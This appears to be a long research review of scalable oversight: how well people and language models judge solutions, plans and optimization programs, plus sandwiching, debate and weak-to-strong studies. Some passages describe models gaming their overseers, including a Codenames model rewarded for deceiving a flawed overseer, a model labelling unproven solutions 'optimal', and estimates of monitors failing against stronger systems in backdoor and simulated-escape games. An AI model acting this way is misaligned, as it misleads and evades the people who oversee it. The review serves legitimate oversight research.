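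This is an inference, because nobody optimized the tours in these experiments to win the participants' approval. MacGregor generated tours at random until he found suitable pairs, and the heuristics that Kyritsis and colleagues used did not take human opinion into account. The closest direct evidence comes from language models. Gao and colleagues found that heavy selection for high reward-model scores eventually lowered the quality of the answers. A human judge might or might not notice the problem before the effect became that large.

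Crossings would become a less useful cue even with an AI system that only tries to find short tours. Removing a crossing always shortens a tour, so a good optimizer removes them all. The overseer must then compare tours that lack the most obvious flaw. In MacGregor's pairs without crossings, people relied on area instead, which was almost uninformative because the tours were nearly equal in length.

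### Mistakes in solved chess positions

Chess endgames offer far more data on human error than tours do, and tablebases give the correct result of each position under perfect play. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They examined positions with at most six pieces, 24.6 million from amateur games online and 880,000 from tournament games between top players. Nearly all of their data concern people choosing their own moves rather than overseeing someone else's.

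They measured a position's difficulty by the share of legal moves that are mistakes. If a player has ten legal moves and eight of them throw away a win, the share is 0.8. Writing β for this share, they found that a simple formula roughly matched how often players went wrong:

error rate = β / (*c* − (*c* − 1)β)

Here a player is *c* times as likely to choose any particular good move as any particular bad one. The best-fitting value of *c* was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. When half the moves are mistakes, the formula gives error rates of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the top players. When nine in ten are mistakes, the rates are about 38% and 8%.

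To compare difficulty with skill and time, Anderson and colleagues trained a program to predict whether an amateur would make a mistake. Half of the test cases were mistakes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 75% of the time when it knew only the position's difficulty, including how many of the possible replies were mistakes. It was right 55% of the time using only the players' ratings and 53% using only the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to difficulty didn't improve the predictions. Raising the share of available moves that were bad by 20 percentage points increased errors more than lowering a player's rating by 600 points, although a player with a 600-point advantage almost always wins.

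Skill mattered more when the researchers compared players in the same position. Ratings alone then predicted mistakes with 62% accuracy, and adding time raised this to 63%. In a few common positions, stronger players made more mistakes than weaker ones. Players who spent longer on a move were also more likely to get it wrong, even in the same position, perhaps because they hesitated when they didn't know what to do.

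If overseers are similar, their average error will depend heavily on which instances the researchers choose, and a good record on easy instances will be weak evidence of how well they judge hard ones. An overseer would also find it hard to know when to be careful, because calculating the share of bad moves requires a tablebase.

Anderson and colleagues also ran a small test of human observers, using a quiz posted on two chess forums that drew about 6,000 answers from 720 people. Each question showed two positions, along with the players' ratings and remaining time, and asked in which one White had gone on to make a mistake. The participants were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program, which had information from the tablebase that they lacked. The participants were also predicting a mistake from the position, which is a different skill from recognizing one after seeing the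 move.

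## How well language models judge solutions and plans

Language models now do much of the judging that would be slow or expensive for people to do, including judging other models' output. Judging an optimizing system's answer may mean deciding whether the answer is allowed, whether it is optimal, or how far it is from the optimum. There is plenty of evidence about whether models can do the first, much less about the second, and almost none about the third.

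The puzzle Blocksworld shows how the three differ. A hand moves one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block A stands on block B, block C stands on the table, and the goal is to have B on A. One plan puts A on C, moves A to the table, and then puts B on A. A judge can follow these steps and confirm that the plan is allowed. To see that it isn't optimal, the judge has to notice that A could have gone straight to the table, which would take two moves instead of three. The gap is 50% if no plan takes only one move, which is easy to prove here because B can't move until A has moved.

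In larger problems, proving that no shorter plan exists is a separate task. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes planning software that returns a certificate of optimality with each plan, so an independent program can check both.

### Is the plan allowed?

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 proposed a plan for each problem, then checked it in a separate query. If it found a mistake, it tried again using its own feedback, up to 15 times. A conventional program then checked every final plan. GPT-4 had accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones.

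That second figure probably overstates how often GPT-4 would approve an invalid plan if it judged the plan once. The loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so most of the final plans were ones it had approved. In a later test on 500 Blocksworld plans, GPT-4 accepted only 19% of the invalid ones (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*). But a judge with that error rate who saw 15 invalid plans in a row would approve at least one of them 95% of the time, if its errors were independent. The same problem affects any overseer whose rejection only sends an AI system back to try again.

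Stechly and colleagues also tried the loop on other puzzles. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph coloring, it must color the points of a network so that no two linked points share a color. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with its familiar words replaced by unrelated ones. The table shows the share of 100 problems that GPT-4 solved in one attempt, with its own criticism, and with feedback from a conventional program that pointed out the first error. The last two columns come from separate tests of GPT-4 as a judge.

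| Puzzle | One attempt | Self-critique | Checking program | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 10% | 21% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 7% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 19% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 97% |

Self-critique made the results worse on every puzzle except ordinary Blocksworld, mainly because GPT-4 rejected answers that were already right. In graph coloring, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings, and its criticisms often mentioned links that did not exist. It judged 72.4% of all colorings accurately, less than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting every one.

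The checking program helped on every puzzle, but its detailed feedback was not the main reason. GPT-4 solved 40% of the coloring problems and 68% of the Blocksworld problems when the researchers asked it the same question up to 15 times, without feedback, and kept the first answer the program accepted.

Newer models are much better at judging whether plans are valid. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on plans from a standard benchmark. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time and rejected about a third of the valid plans. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time, even with its reasoning effort set to low.

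The models also translated each plan into a formal description for a conventional program to check. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy to 95.9%, excluding the 7% of plans for which the program gave no verdict. The program was reliable, but it checked only the translations, and some of GPT-5's translations did not fully match the original plans.

Judges did less well on plans for household tasks. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) compared how well four models found faulty steps. At least 98% of the steps DeepSeek-R1 flagged were real errors, but it missed about a third of the errors. Gemini 2.5 found 84 to 89% of the errors, and more than 96% of its flags were correct. These models are all more than a year old, so current ones may do better.

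If a problem has exact rules, a short program can check without error whether a solution is allowed, so an overseer doesn't need a language model for that. Judgment matters more when the rules are in ordinary language and somebody first has to translate them into exact ones.

### Does the program describe the right problem?

A solver's proof is only as reliable as the problem description it receives, and Wang and colleagues found that language models asked for efficient programs sometimes insert unverified bounds. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (July 2026), Li and Hai developed tests that can catch some errors in a problem description written by a language model, even when the right answer is unknown, and compared these tests with language-model judges.

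Suppose a firm has to deliver at least 100 crates and has promised its drivers at least 12 trips. Each trip in a new van carries 10 crates and costs 20, while each trip in an old van carries 5 and costs 30. The cheapest plan is 12 trips in new vans, for 240. Suppose a language model translates this problem for a solver and writes "at most 100 crates" by mistake. Twelve trips in new vans would deliver 120 crates, so the solver chooses 8 trips in new vans and 4 in old ones, for 280. This plan meets both original requirements, so checking it against them would not reveal the mistake. The solver reports the plan as optimal, although it costs 17% more than the cheapest one.

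The test raises the order from 100 crates to 110 and runs the solver again. The solver now returns 10 trips in new vans and 2 in old ones, at a cost of 260. The minimum cost has fallen by 20 even though the firm has more to deliver. That can't happen in a correct program, because any plan that delivers at least 110 crates also delivers at least 100. A relaxation's minimum is a lower bound for the same reason. The two runs are a certificate that the program is wrong, and anyone can repeat them without knowing that the right answer was 240.

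Other mistakes need a different kind of test. If the program multiplied the new vans' cost by ten, raising any single number would still move the total in the right direction. But swapping all the data for new and old vans only exchanges their names, so the minimum should stay the same. In the faulty program, the minimum drops from 600 to 240.

A program can pass the tests and still be wrong. If it left out the promise of 12 trips altogether, raising that number to 15 would not change the cost. The test would have to accept this result, because the cost can also stay the same in a correct program. When Li and Hai deliberately removed constraints, their tests detected none of the removals without a reference version of the problem.

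The tests also depend on a language model correctly working out from the description what each number means. If it mistakes the 10 crates that a new van can carry for an order to fill, the test will check that raising this number raises the cost. Larger vans may lower the cost, so the test may flag a correct program. A "gated" version reduces this problem by skipping a test when the program doesn't use the number the way its label implies. The strict version runs every test.

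### What the judge caught and what it wrongly accused

Li and Hai collected 5,769 programs that a small language model had written for four sets of problems. They counted a program as faulty if its optimal value differed from the published answer. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash, flagged 96.5% of the faulty programs, but also 35.6% of those with the right value. The study's tests flagged fewer of the programs with the right value, 16.1% in the strict version and 7.2% in the gated version. However, the study's counts imply that even the strict version caught only about 20% of the faulty programs.

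Li and Hai reviewed all 155 programs that had the right value but were flagged by the strict tests on one set of problems. They found that 36 (23%) were defective and had reached the right value by coincidence. In the other cases, the language model had misread what a number or name in the description referred to. Some of the errors the judge reported may also have been real, so 35.6% may not be exactly its false-alarm rate.

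The published answers were not fully reliable either, since 18 of 207 in the same set did not match the benchmark's own reference program. Certified optima would have removed the uncertainty about the correct values, but a program could still reach the correct value by coincidence.

A smaller test used 60 programs known to be correct and 132 with a planted error. The judge flagged 92% of the programs with errors and 20% of the correct ones. Taking the majority of five verdicts reduced the false alarm rate to 12% without missing more errors. A version with longer reasoning had a false alarm rate of 30%. Most of the false alarms were for programs that allowed fractional quantities, such as half a van, as the reference program also did. An overseer might reasonably agree with the judge on some of these.

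The judge was as confident in its mistaken verdicts as in its correct ones, so its confidence didn't show which were correct. The tests flagged none of 326 correct programs when Li and Hai supplied the meaning of each number. Li and Hai suggest acting on the tests' flags first and treating the judge's flags as advice. Together, the tests and the judge caught 106 of the 108 detectable planted errors.

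Despite its many false alarms, the judge was useful for choosing among programs. On the set of problems that Li and Hai reviewed, the small model had written up to eight usable programs per problem. Picking one at random gave the right value 36.8% of the time, and a perfect choice would have given it 50.6% of the time. The judge's choice was right 43.9% of the time, which is about half of the possible gain over random choice. A majority vote among the programs' answers achieved about a fifth of that gain.

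A judge can also struggle even when it is given a correct program. For the *NLData2Opt* benchmark, Liu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini compare candidate programs with a correct one and score them from 0 to 10. The researchers then scored 108 of Claude Opus 4.6's programs themselves, using the same instructions. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.39 and the ordinary correlation was 0.30, so the judge's scores could account for only about 9% of the variance in the human scores.

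GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a current model might agree with people more closely. All the programs came from one strong model, so they may have been too similar in quality for a high correlation. The correlation doesn't show whether the judge was too generous or too harsh. Like Landesberg's test of answers to different prompts, it also doesn't show how well a judge would choose between two answers to the same task, because it was measured across tasks.

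Problem difficulty also seems to affect how well language models judge. *Opt-Verifier* (2026), a system in which language models check both the program and its solution, reports a precision of 92 to 93% on easy problems and 83 to 86% on hard ones.

### Is the answer optimal?

A program can return an optimal solution and label it optimal without having proved that it is. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) checked for this in programs that twelve models wrote for 81 instances with known optima. The models had to use a prescribed method and could label a solution "optimal" only if their program had proved that no better one existed. Otherwise they had to label it "feasible", which carried no penalty.

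One of the problems was to cut long rolls of material into the widths customers had ordered, using as few rolls as possible. A cutting pattern lists the pieces cut from one roll. There may be far too many patterns to consider at once, so the program starts with a few and adds new ones as long as they improve a relaxation that allows fractions of a roll. It then uses Gurobi to find the best whole-number solution with only the patterns found so far.

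On one instance, Claude Sonnet 5's program returned 87 rolls and labeled this optimal because Gurobi had reported an optimal result. But Gurobi had proved only that 87 was the best possible with the patterns it was given, and another pattern might have made 86 possible. The program could have checked by rounding up the relaxation's bound. A bound of 86.3 would prove that 87 is optimal, but a bound of 85.6 would round up to only 86 and leave the question open.

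The optimum was 87, so the claim was true, but the program had not proved it. After GPT-6 Astra, acting as judge, explained the problem, Claude Sonnet 5 revised the program to compare the two numbers. The new program returned the same 87 rolls, this time with a proof. In ten fresh attempts without the explanation, Claude Sonnet 5 made the same mistake every time.

Cheng and colleagues found 96 unproven claims of optimality in 1,429 attempts, and 92 of them came from Claude Sonnet 5. Eight of the twelve models made none, so the mistake is avoidable. At least 81 of the 96 attempts returned an allowed solution within 1% of the optimum. An overseer who checked only results would have found the claims fairly accurate, and might have kept trusting them on harder instances where the same shortcut could fail.

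A missing proof of optimality is also weak evidence that a solution can be improved. The programs that Cheng and colleagues wrote for comparison left 27 of the 81 solutions without such a proof, but 24 of those 27 were optimal.

The study provides less evidence about how well models judge optimality. GPT-6 Astra read each program's code and decided whether it followed the rules, including the rule about proof. It did not have to decide whether a better solution existed. The researchers read its reasons for every rejection but did not review the programs it accepted, so it is unclear how many unproven claims it missed.

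*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) asked models to find exact limits themselves, such as the largest constant *C* for which *a* + *b* ≥ *C*√(*ab*) holds for all positive *a* and *b* (the answer is 2). Many models gave the right answer without a sound argument for it. Counting only answers with sound reasoning lowered their scores by up to 65.5 percentage points, and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%. These results no longer reflect what models can do, but they show why a judge's correct guess about a limit can't replace a certificate.

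An overseer can avoid having to judge a solution by requiring proof that it works and that no better one exists. *The Refutation Gap* (2026), a study of the smallest possible circuits, reports a result as proved only if one program has checked the circuit and an independent program has checked the proof that no smaller circuit exists. All 111 proofs passed, although the largest was 301 megabytes and took 440 seconds to check. This method works only when the optimizer can produce a proof.

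### How far is it from optimal?

No published study seems to have asked a language model to estimate the percentage gap between a finished solution and the optimum, then checked the estimate against a certified optimum. Models' accuracy in checking plans is a poor guide to how well they would estimate the gap, since a judge can confirm that every step of a plan is allowed without knowing how much shorter the plan could be.

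The closest evidence comes from *GRIMIP*, in which a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, predicts how well a solver will perform with different settings. The predicted number combines the gap between solution and bound over the whole run, so it measures the solver's progress, not the quality of one solution. The model ranked 70% of pairs of settings correctly, but its average prediction was 181, while the true average was 195. Lower numbers are better, so its predictions were about 7% too optimistic on average.

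The model was also overconfident. It gave a margin of error with each prediction. The true value should have fallen within that margin about 68% of the time, but did so only 48% of the time.

The predictions improved as the model saw more results for the same instance. On the 31 instances with at least eight rounds, its accuracy in ordering pairs rose from 67% in the first four rounds to 76% in the next four, and its average error fell from 18.7% to 15.2%. This suggests feedback on earlier estimates might also help a judge of finished solutions. However, the model could see how other settings had performed on the instance it was judging, while an overseer would usually have to learn from other instances, whose typical gaps may be quite different.

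Some systems already use language models to score tours, but without asking for a percentage. *Visual Reasoning and Multi-Agent Approach in Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs)* (2024) describes a judge that ranks several tours from pictures and is instructed to prefer those with fewer crossings and paths that are easy to follow. Crossings also influenced people in MacGregor's experiment, where they were a misleading guide to tour length.

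A current model that can run code might not need to judge by eye. It can compute a bound or even solve a small instance exactly, and its estimate would then be as good as the calculation. On larger instances it may have only a weak bound and its own best attempt, and nobody has tested whether it would recognize how little it can infer from these about the true gap.

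## Sandwiching experiments with assisted overseers

An overseer can get help judging an AI system's work by questioning the system, asking a second model to look for mistakes, or searching for evidence. Researchers have tested whether such help makes people better judges, mostly on questions with one right answer. The results are mixed, and people who received help often became more confident without becoming more accurate.

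### Cotra's proposal

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to practice overseeing systems that know more than their overseers. One of her examples was medical advice from GPT-3, a leading language model of the time. Its training data included more medical research than any one doctor had read, but also a great deal of bad advice, and it could repeat either. People without medical training would try to get only good advice from it, without consulting a doctor or a textbook. Doctors would then check how well they had done.

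In the design Bowman and colleagues describe, the non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort, but lack some knowledge or skill they would need to do it alone. The model has most of that knowledge but does not reliably use it as intended. Cotra called the design sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'.

The non-experts keep working with the model until they believe it is doing the task well, and the experts then tell them whether they were right. Researchers can repeat this with different oversight methods. The goal is to find a method that works on the first attempt, without experts to check the result.

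Cotra wanted to study "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or writing stories, where nobody can specify an exact measure of success. She considered Go less useful because wins and losses already provide a good training signal. Problems with certified optima are more like Go in this respect, so using them changes the kind of task and also replaces the experts with a certificate.

Researchers still use the sandwiching design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model that is writing a product requirements document, and the experiment measures how well the document reflects what they wanted.

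### Chatting with an unreliable model

Bowman and colleagues ran a first, simplified test in 2022. They gave people multiple-choice questions and a chat window connected to a language model that often made mistakes. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, not enough to read the story, but the model had the full text.

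| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model's best result. They had learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer choice separately, resetting the conversation each time to see whether the model contradicted itself. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations they could look up in the story.

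The experiment was small, with five people per task and 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues left out one person per task who had done better alone than the model, since that person didn't fit the non-expert role. No experts took part, because the questions came with an answer key. Participants saw the right answer after each question, which let them learn which strategies worked, but someone overseeing a system on unsolved problems would not get this feedback.

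With the model's help, participants also went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident on MMLU, as their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% and their accuracy from 57% to 75%. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. The vote treated the participants' opinions as independent, although they had all consulted the same model.

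### Knowing when to defer

People can beat a model without being able to tell when it is wrong. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed Bowman and colleagues' data and suggested that the gains probably came partly from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest.

A rough calculation shows how well this could work. Suppose participants knew a share *k* of the MMLU answers and guessed among four choices otherwise. Their unaided score then implies

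*k* + (1 − *k*) / 4 = 0.572

so *k* is about 43%. If they kept those answers and accepted the model's on the other 57%, and the model was right on 57.2% of these, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. The real participants scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the model was probably less accurate on questions that people also found hard. It still shows that a gain of 18 points need not involve any skill at judging the model's answers. For QuALITY the same calculation gives 72%, which is below the actual 76.8%.

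The reanalysis supports this explanation only indirectly. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer on MMLU and 5.6 before a wrong one. The difference was larger when the experiment was repeated (3.6 against 5.8). These results fit a strategy of answering and deferring quickly, but people may also talk longer about harder questions. The pattern did not appear on QuALITY, where participants could check the model's claims against the story.

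The distinction matters because the strategy stops being useful as models improve. Once a model knows nearly everything its overseer knows, the overseer can contribute few answers of their own and can only accept the model's answers to the remaining questions.

### Two experiments on unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions on subjects that participants would know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with help from a chatbot that got exactly three of the four right. The researchers told them that the chatbot was usually but not always right.

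Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterward. If they had accepted every answer the chatbot gave when asked directly, they would have scored 75%.

The chatbot's initial answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants still reached the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of the 72, the chatbot switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants found contradictions in its claims, worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways, or both. Participants therefore exposed the mistake through their own questioning in only about a fifth of the 192 cases. Looking for contradictions would work less well against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

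Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. This did not clearly improve their overall accuracy, but they were less inclined to adopt the chatbot's answer and did better when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that last comparison, so it needs another test.

The second experiment gave people much more time, with 106 freelancers each answering 48 questions over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and explanation, which were right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Experts thought only about 40% of the points would help a non-expert, so better suggestions might have improved scores.

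On average, participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even in a group that earned $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. Someone who finds that several statements in an explanation are true may become more confident in its conclusion, even if the mistake is elsewhere.

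Another possible reason is that online sources were misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. A large group doing the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers could have separated the two explanations, but only ten people worked that way. They also averaged 73%, though two of them scored higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers.

Recchia and colleagues write that their results concern simple methods and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. The models they used were also much weaker than current ones. The paper's most useful contribution may be its comparison with accepting every answer, a minimum baseline that an oversight method should beat.

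### When help improves judgment

Newer studies have found the same difficulty with other kinds of help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5 points, which could have been chance, and people adopted its wrong suggestion 61% of the time.

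Helping people find errors faster doesn't necessarily make their judgments more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often didn't run the test that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others.

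*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a better result. It studied requests for courts to rule against defendants who had not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers caught most of their AI assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from its good advice than they lost from its bad advice. On most legal requirements, they also did better than the assistant alone. One possible reason is that they could check each requirement separately.

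The form of the help probably matters too. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), one promising approach is to show people search results and other evidence but not the model's verdict. For example, someone overseeing a delivery route might see a list of its longest detours but not the AI system's verdict that the route is nearly optimal.

### Honest and dishonest advisers at chess

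In most of these experiments, the AI made honest mistakes. Two amateur games of "deception chess" tested what happens when some advisers want the overseer to fail. In each game, a weak player faced a chess program that was meant to be too strong for them. Three stronger players advised the weak player by text chat, but two secretly wanted the weak player to lose. The result showed whether the player had used the advice well, and a chess engine could evaluate individual moves afterward.

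The player won the first game but put a 70% probability on a dishonest adviser being the honest one. That adviser had spent most of the game earning trust with good suggestions while waiting for a chance to do harm. He once invented a danger to the player's queen to steer the player away from the move all three advisers thought was best. Engine analysis later showed that the danger was real and that the lie had saved the game. The chess program also played much worse than this adviser had expected, so he never got a real chance to make the player lose.

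The skill gap was larger in the second game because the player was new to chess and the advisers were stronger than in the first. He lost after following a dishonest adviser's suggestion to capture a piece, a move the honest adviser had called a terrible blunder. He was short of time, had trouble with chess notation and had not understood that two advisers were lying.

The two games illustrate how a difference in skill might matter, though two are too few to show how often honest advice wins. The first player found it easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones himself. The second player couldn't follow an argument more than a move or two ahead, so the advisers had to appeal to general principles, which were as easy to cite for a bad move as for a good one.

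The first game also shows why researchers should score trust and outcomes separately. The player won despite trusting the wrong person, so someone who looked only at the result would have concluded that the oversight had worked.

### Learning chess from a weaker model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used chess puzzles to study a different problem. At OpenAI, they asked how much a strong model can learn from a weak supervisor's answers. Each puzzle was a position with a listed best first move, which served as the truth. They first trained a small language model on the listed moves and had it label new puzzles, with some mistakes. They then trained a larger model on those labels and compared it with an identical model trained on the correct moves. Their measure was

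performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the score of the model trained on correct moves. If the supervisor solves 30% of the puzzles, the student 40% and the ceiling model 70%, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap.

The students recovered almost nothing with the weakest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the two models were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share, although on ordinary language tasks they recovered a larger one. Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one it learned from, improved the chess results.

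These models are now old. The supervisor only supplied training labels and never judged the student's moves, so the experiment shows how a supervisor's mistakes affect a stronger model but not whether the supervisor would detect when that model played badly.

### Flawed overseers in a word game

In another experiment, an AI system learned to exploit its overseer's mistakes, and researchers could calculate exactly how large those mistakes were. They trained a small language model on a simplified version of the party game Codenames. The model received six good words and four bad ones and gave a one-word clue. A fixed program then picked words in order of their similarity to the clue, stopping when it reached a bad one. The true score was the number of good words picked.

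The overseers were simple programs with built-in flaws. A negligent overseer ignored some of the bad words, for instance, and so tended to overrate clues that would lead to them. The researchers compared three methods of oversight:

| Method | What the overseer had to do | Comparisons per clue |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | Work out the score from all the words | 9.0 |
| Consultancy | Check the words that the model said its clue would reach | 4.5 |
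| Critiques | Check a second model's claims that a bad word would come first | 2.3 |

Consultancy made up for an overseer who didn't look through all the good words, because the model had to name them. Critiques also made up for one who ignored bad words, because the second model pointed them out. Neither method helped with a biased overseer, who misjudged how similar two words were, because the overseer still had to make that judgment.

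To make the test harder, the researchers also rewarded the model for deceiving the overseer:

reward = *R*ₒ + α(*R*ₒ − *R*ᵣ)

Here *R*ₒ is the flawed overseer's reward, *R*ᵣ is the reward from the same method with a flawless overseer, and α sets how strongly the model gains from being overrated. In one comparison under direct scoring, this extra incentive lowered the true score by about 0.65 words but the overseer's score by only about 0.05, so the overseer would hardly have noticed the decline. Consultancy was harder to exploit. The true score fell by only about 0.3, even with a worse flaw and twice the incentive.

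With a flawed overseer, the true score tended to level off during training even without the extra incentive, while the overseer's score kept rising. In a separate test with clues chosen by searching random candidates, the difference between the two scores grew as the search became more thorough. Gao and colleagues had found a similar pattern with reward models, but in these experiments the true score was exact.

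The experiment still measured only how much the overseer overrated a clue, not how far the clue was from the best possible one. Researchers also knew this overseer's flaws in advance, whereas they would first have to discover the flaws of a human overseer.

### Does honesty pay?

An overseer can be accurate just because the AI system is usually honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a judge who believes everything. If the AI chooses the right answer 90% of the time, the judge is also right 90% of the time, even though it provides no oversight.

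Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures whether a method rewards an AI more for arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. In one run the AI argues for the true answer, and the judge then gives that answer a probability *p*(true). In another it argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer a probability *p*(false). The measure is

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

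If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the result is about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. The judge who believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1 and scores 0, so the AI gains nothing from honesty.

The logarithm can give a poor judge a high score. A judge who gives the truth a probability of 0.2 and the falsehood 0.1 scores 0.69, more than the judge in the first example, despite usually rejecting the truth. In their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used another version, which simplifies to 2(*p*(true) − *p*(false)). It gives the first judge 0.4 and the second 0.2, which ranks them more sensibly.

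One experiment measured the incentive for honesty under different oversight methods, using 100 school math problems and a small language model as the judge. Debate, in which two AIs argued for opposite answers, gave the strongest incentive. Letting the judge question a single AI did worse than having the judge answer alone, possibly because the AI could persuade the judge to make mistakes. The test assumes that a model told to argue for a wrong answer behaves like one that is actually trying to deceive, and it requires knowing the right answer.

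### Estimating success against stronger systems

Engels and colleagues tried to predict how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. If *E*ₕ is the rating of the system trying to evade oversight and *E*ₘ is the monitor's, the monitor's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₕ − *E*ₘ)/400))

A monitor rated 400 points lower in the game therefore wins 1 time in 11. But a difference in general ability may count for more or less in a particular game. Engels and colleagues took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, measured its strength in both roles, and fitted lines relating the two. They then estimated the monitor's success against a system with a general rating 400 points higher:

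| Game | How researchers knew who had won | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Answer key | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding a hidden opponent) | Secretly assigned roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | Tests of the code, and whether the monitor flagged it | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape from an AI company | Another language model's ruling | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less encouraging than it looks because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games.

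The estimates allow for oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. More steps make each comparison easier, but every step has to succeed. For example, if each of three steps has a 90% chance of success, all three succeed only 73% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game, assuming that the steps are independent.

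They also assumed that the fitted lines don't level off beyond the models they tested, but a simple test game shows that they sometimes do. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Like the game of removing one or two stones, it has a simple perfect strategy. Stronger models wrote programs that played better, until the models found this strategy. Further capability then made no difference. Ability may level off in the same way on other problems with an attainable optimum.

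Other assumptions concern behavior. The models deceived their monitors because the researchers told them to, and a model trained to deceive might do it better. In the simulated escape, a model's plan only had to convince the narrator. Recchia and colleagues add that every judge got debate questions of the same difficulty. Better judges may have done well because they already knew the answers, not because they evaluated the arguments better.

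### What right-or-wrong questions leave out

Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake an overseer makes. Suppose two overseers each check 50 correct solutions and 50 faulty ones. One accepts 10 faulty solutions and rejects 10 correct ones, while the other accepts no faulty solutions but rejects 20 correct ones. Both are right 80% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found, across 4,551 judgments by language models, that detailed records of how the work was done made some models reject more correct work without making them worse at telling correct work from faulty work.

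Asking overseers to locate a mistake gives more information than asking them whether a solution is correct. For *FindTheFlaws* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues collected long solutions in medicine, math, science, coding and Lojban, in which experts marked the errors. But according to an earlier version (2025), leading models already matched or exceeded conservative estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets. The collection is therefore more useful for testing weaker judges than for testing people who oversee the best models.

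Neither a verdict nor the location of an error shows how large a misjudgment is. If the question is whether a route is within 5% of the optimum, approving a route 6% longer than the optimum counts as one mistake, the same as approving one 40% longer. Confidence doesn't show the size either, because an overseer may be 80% sure that the route is within 5% without having any idea how bad it would be otherwise.

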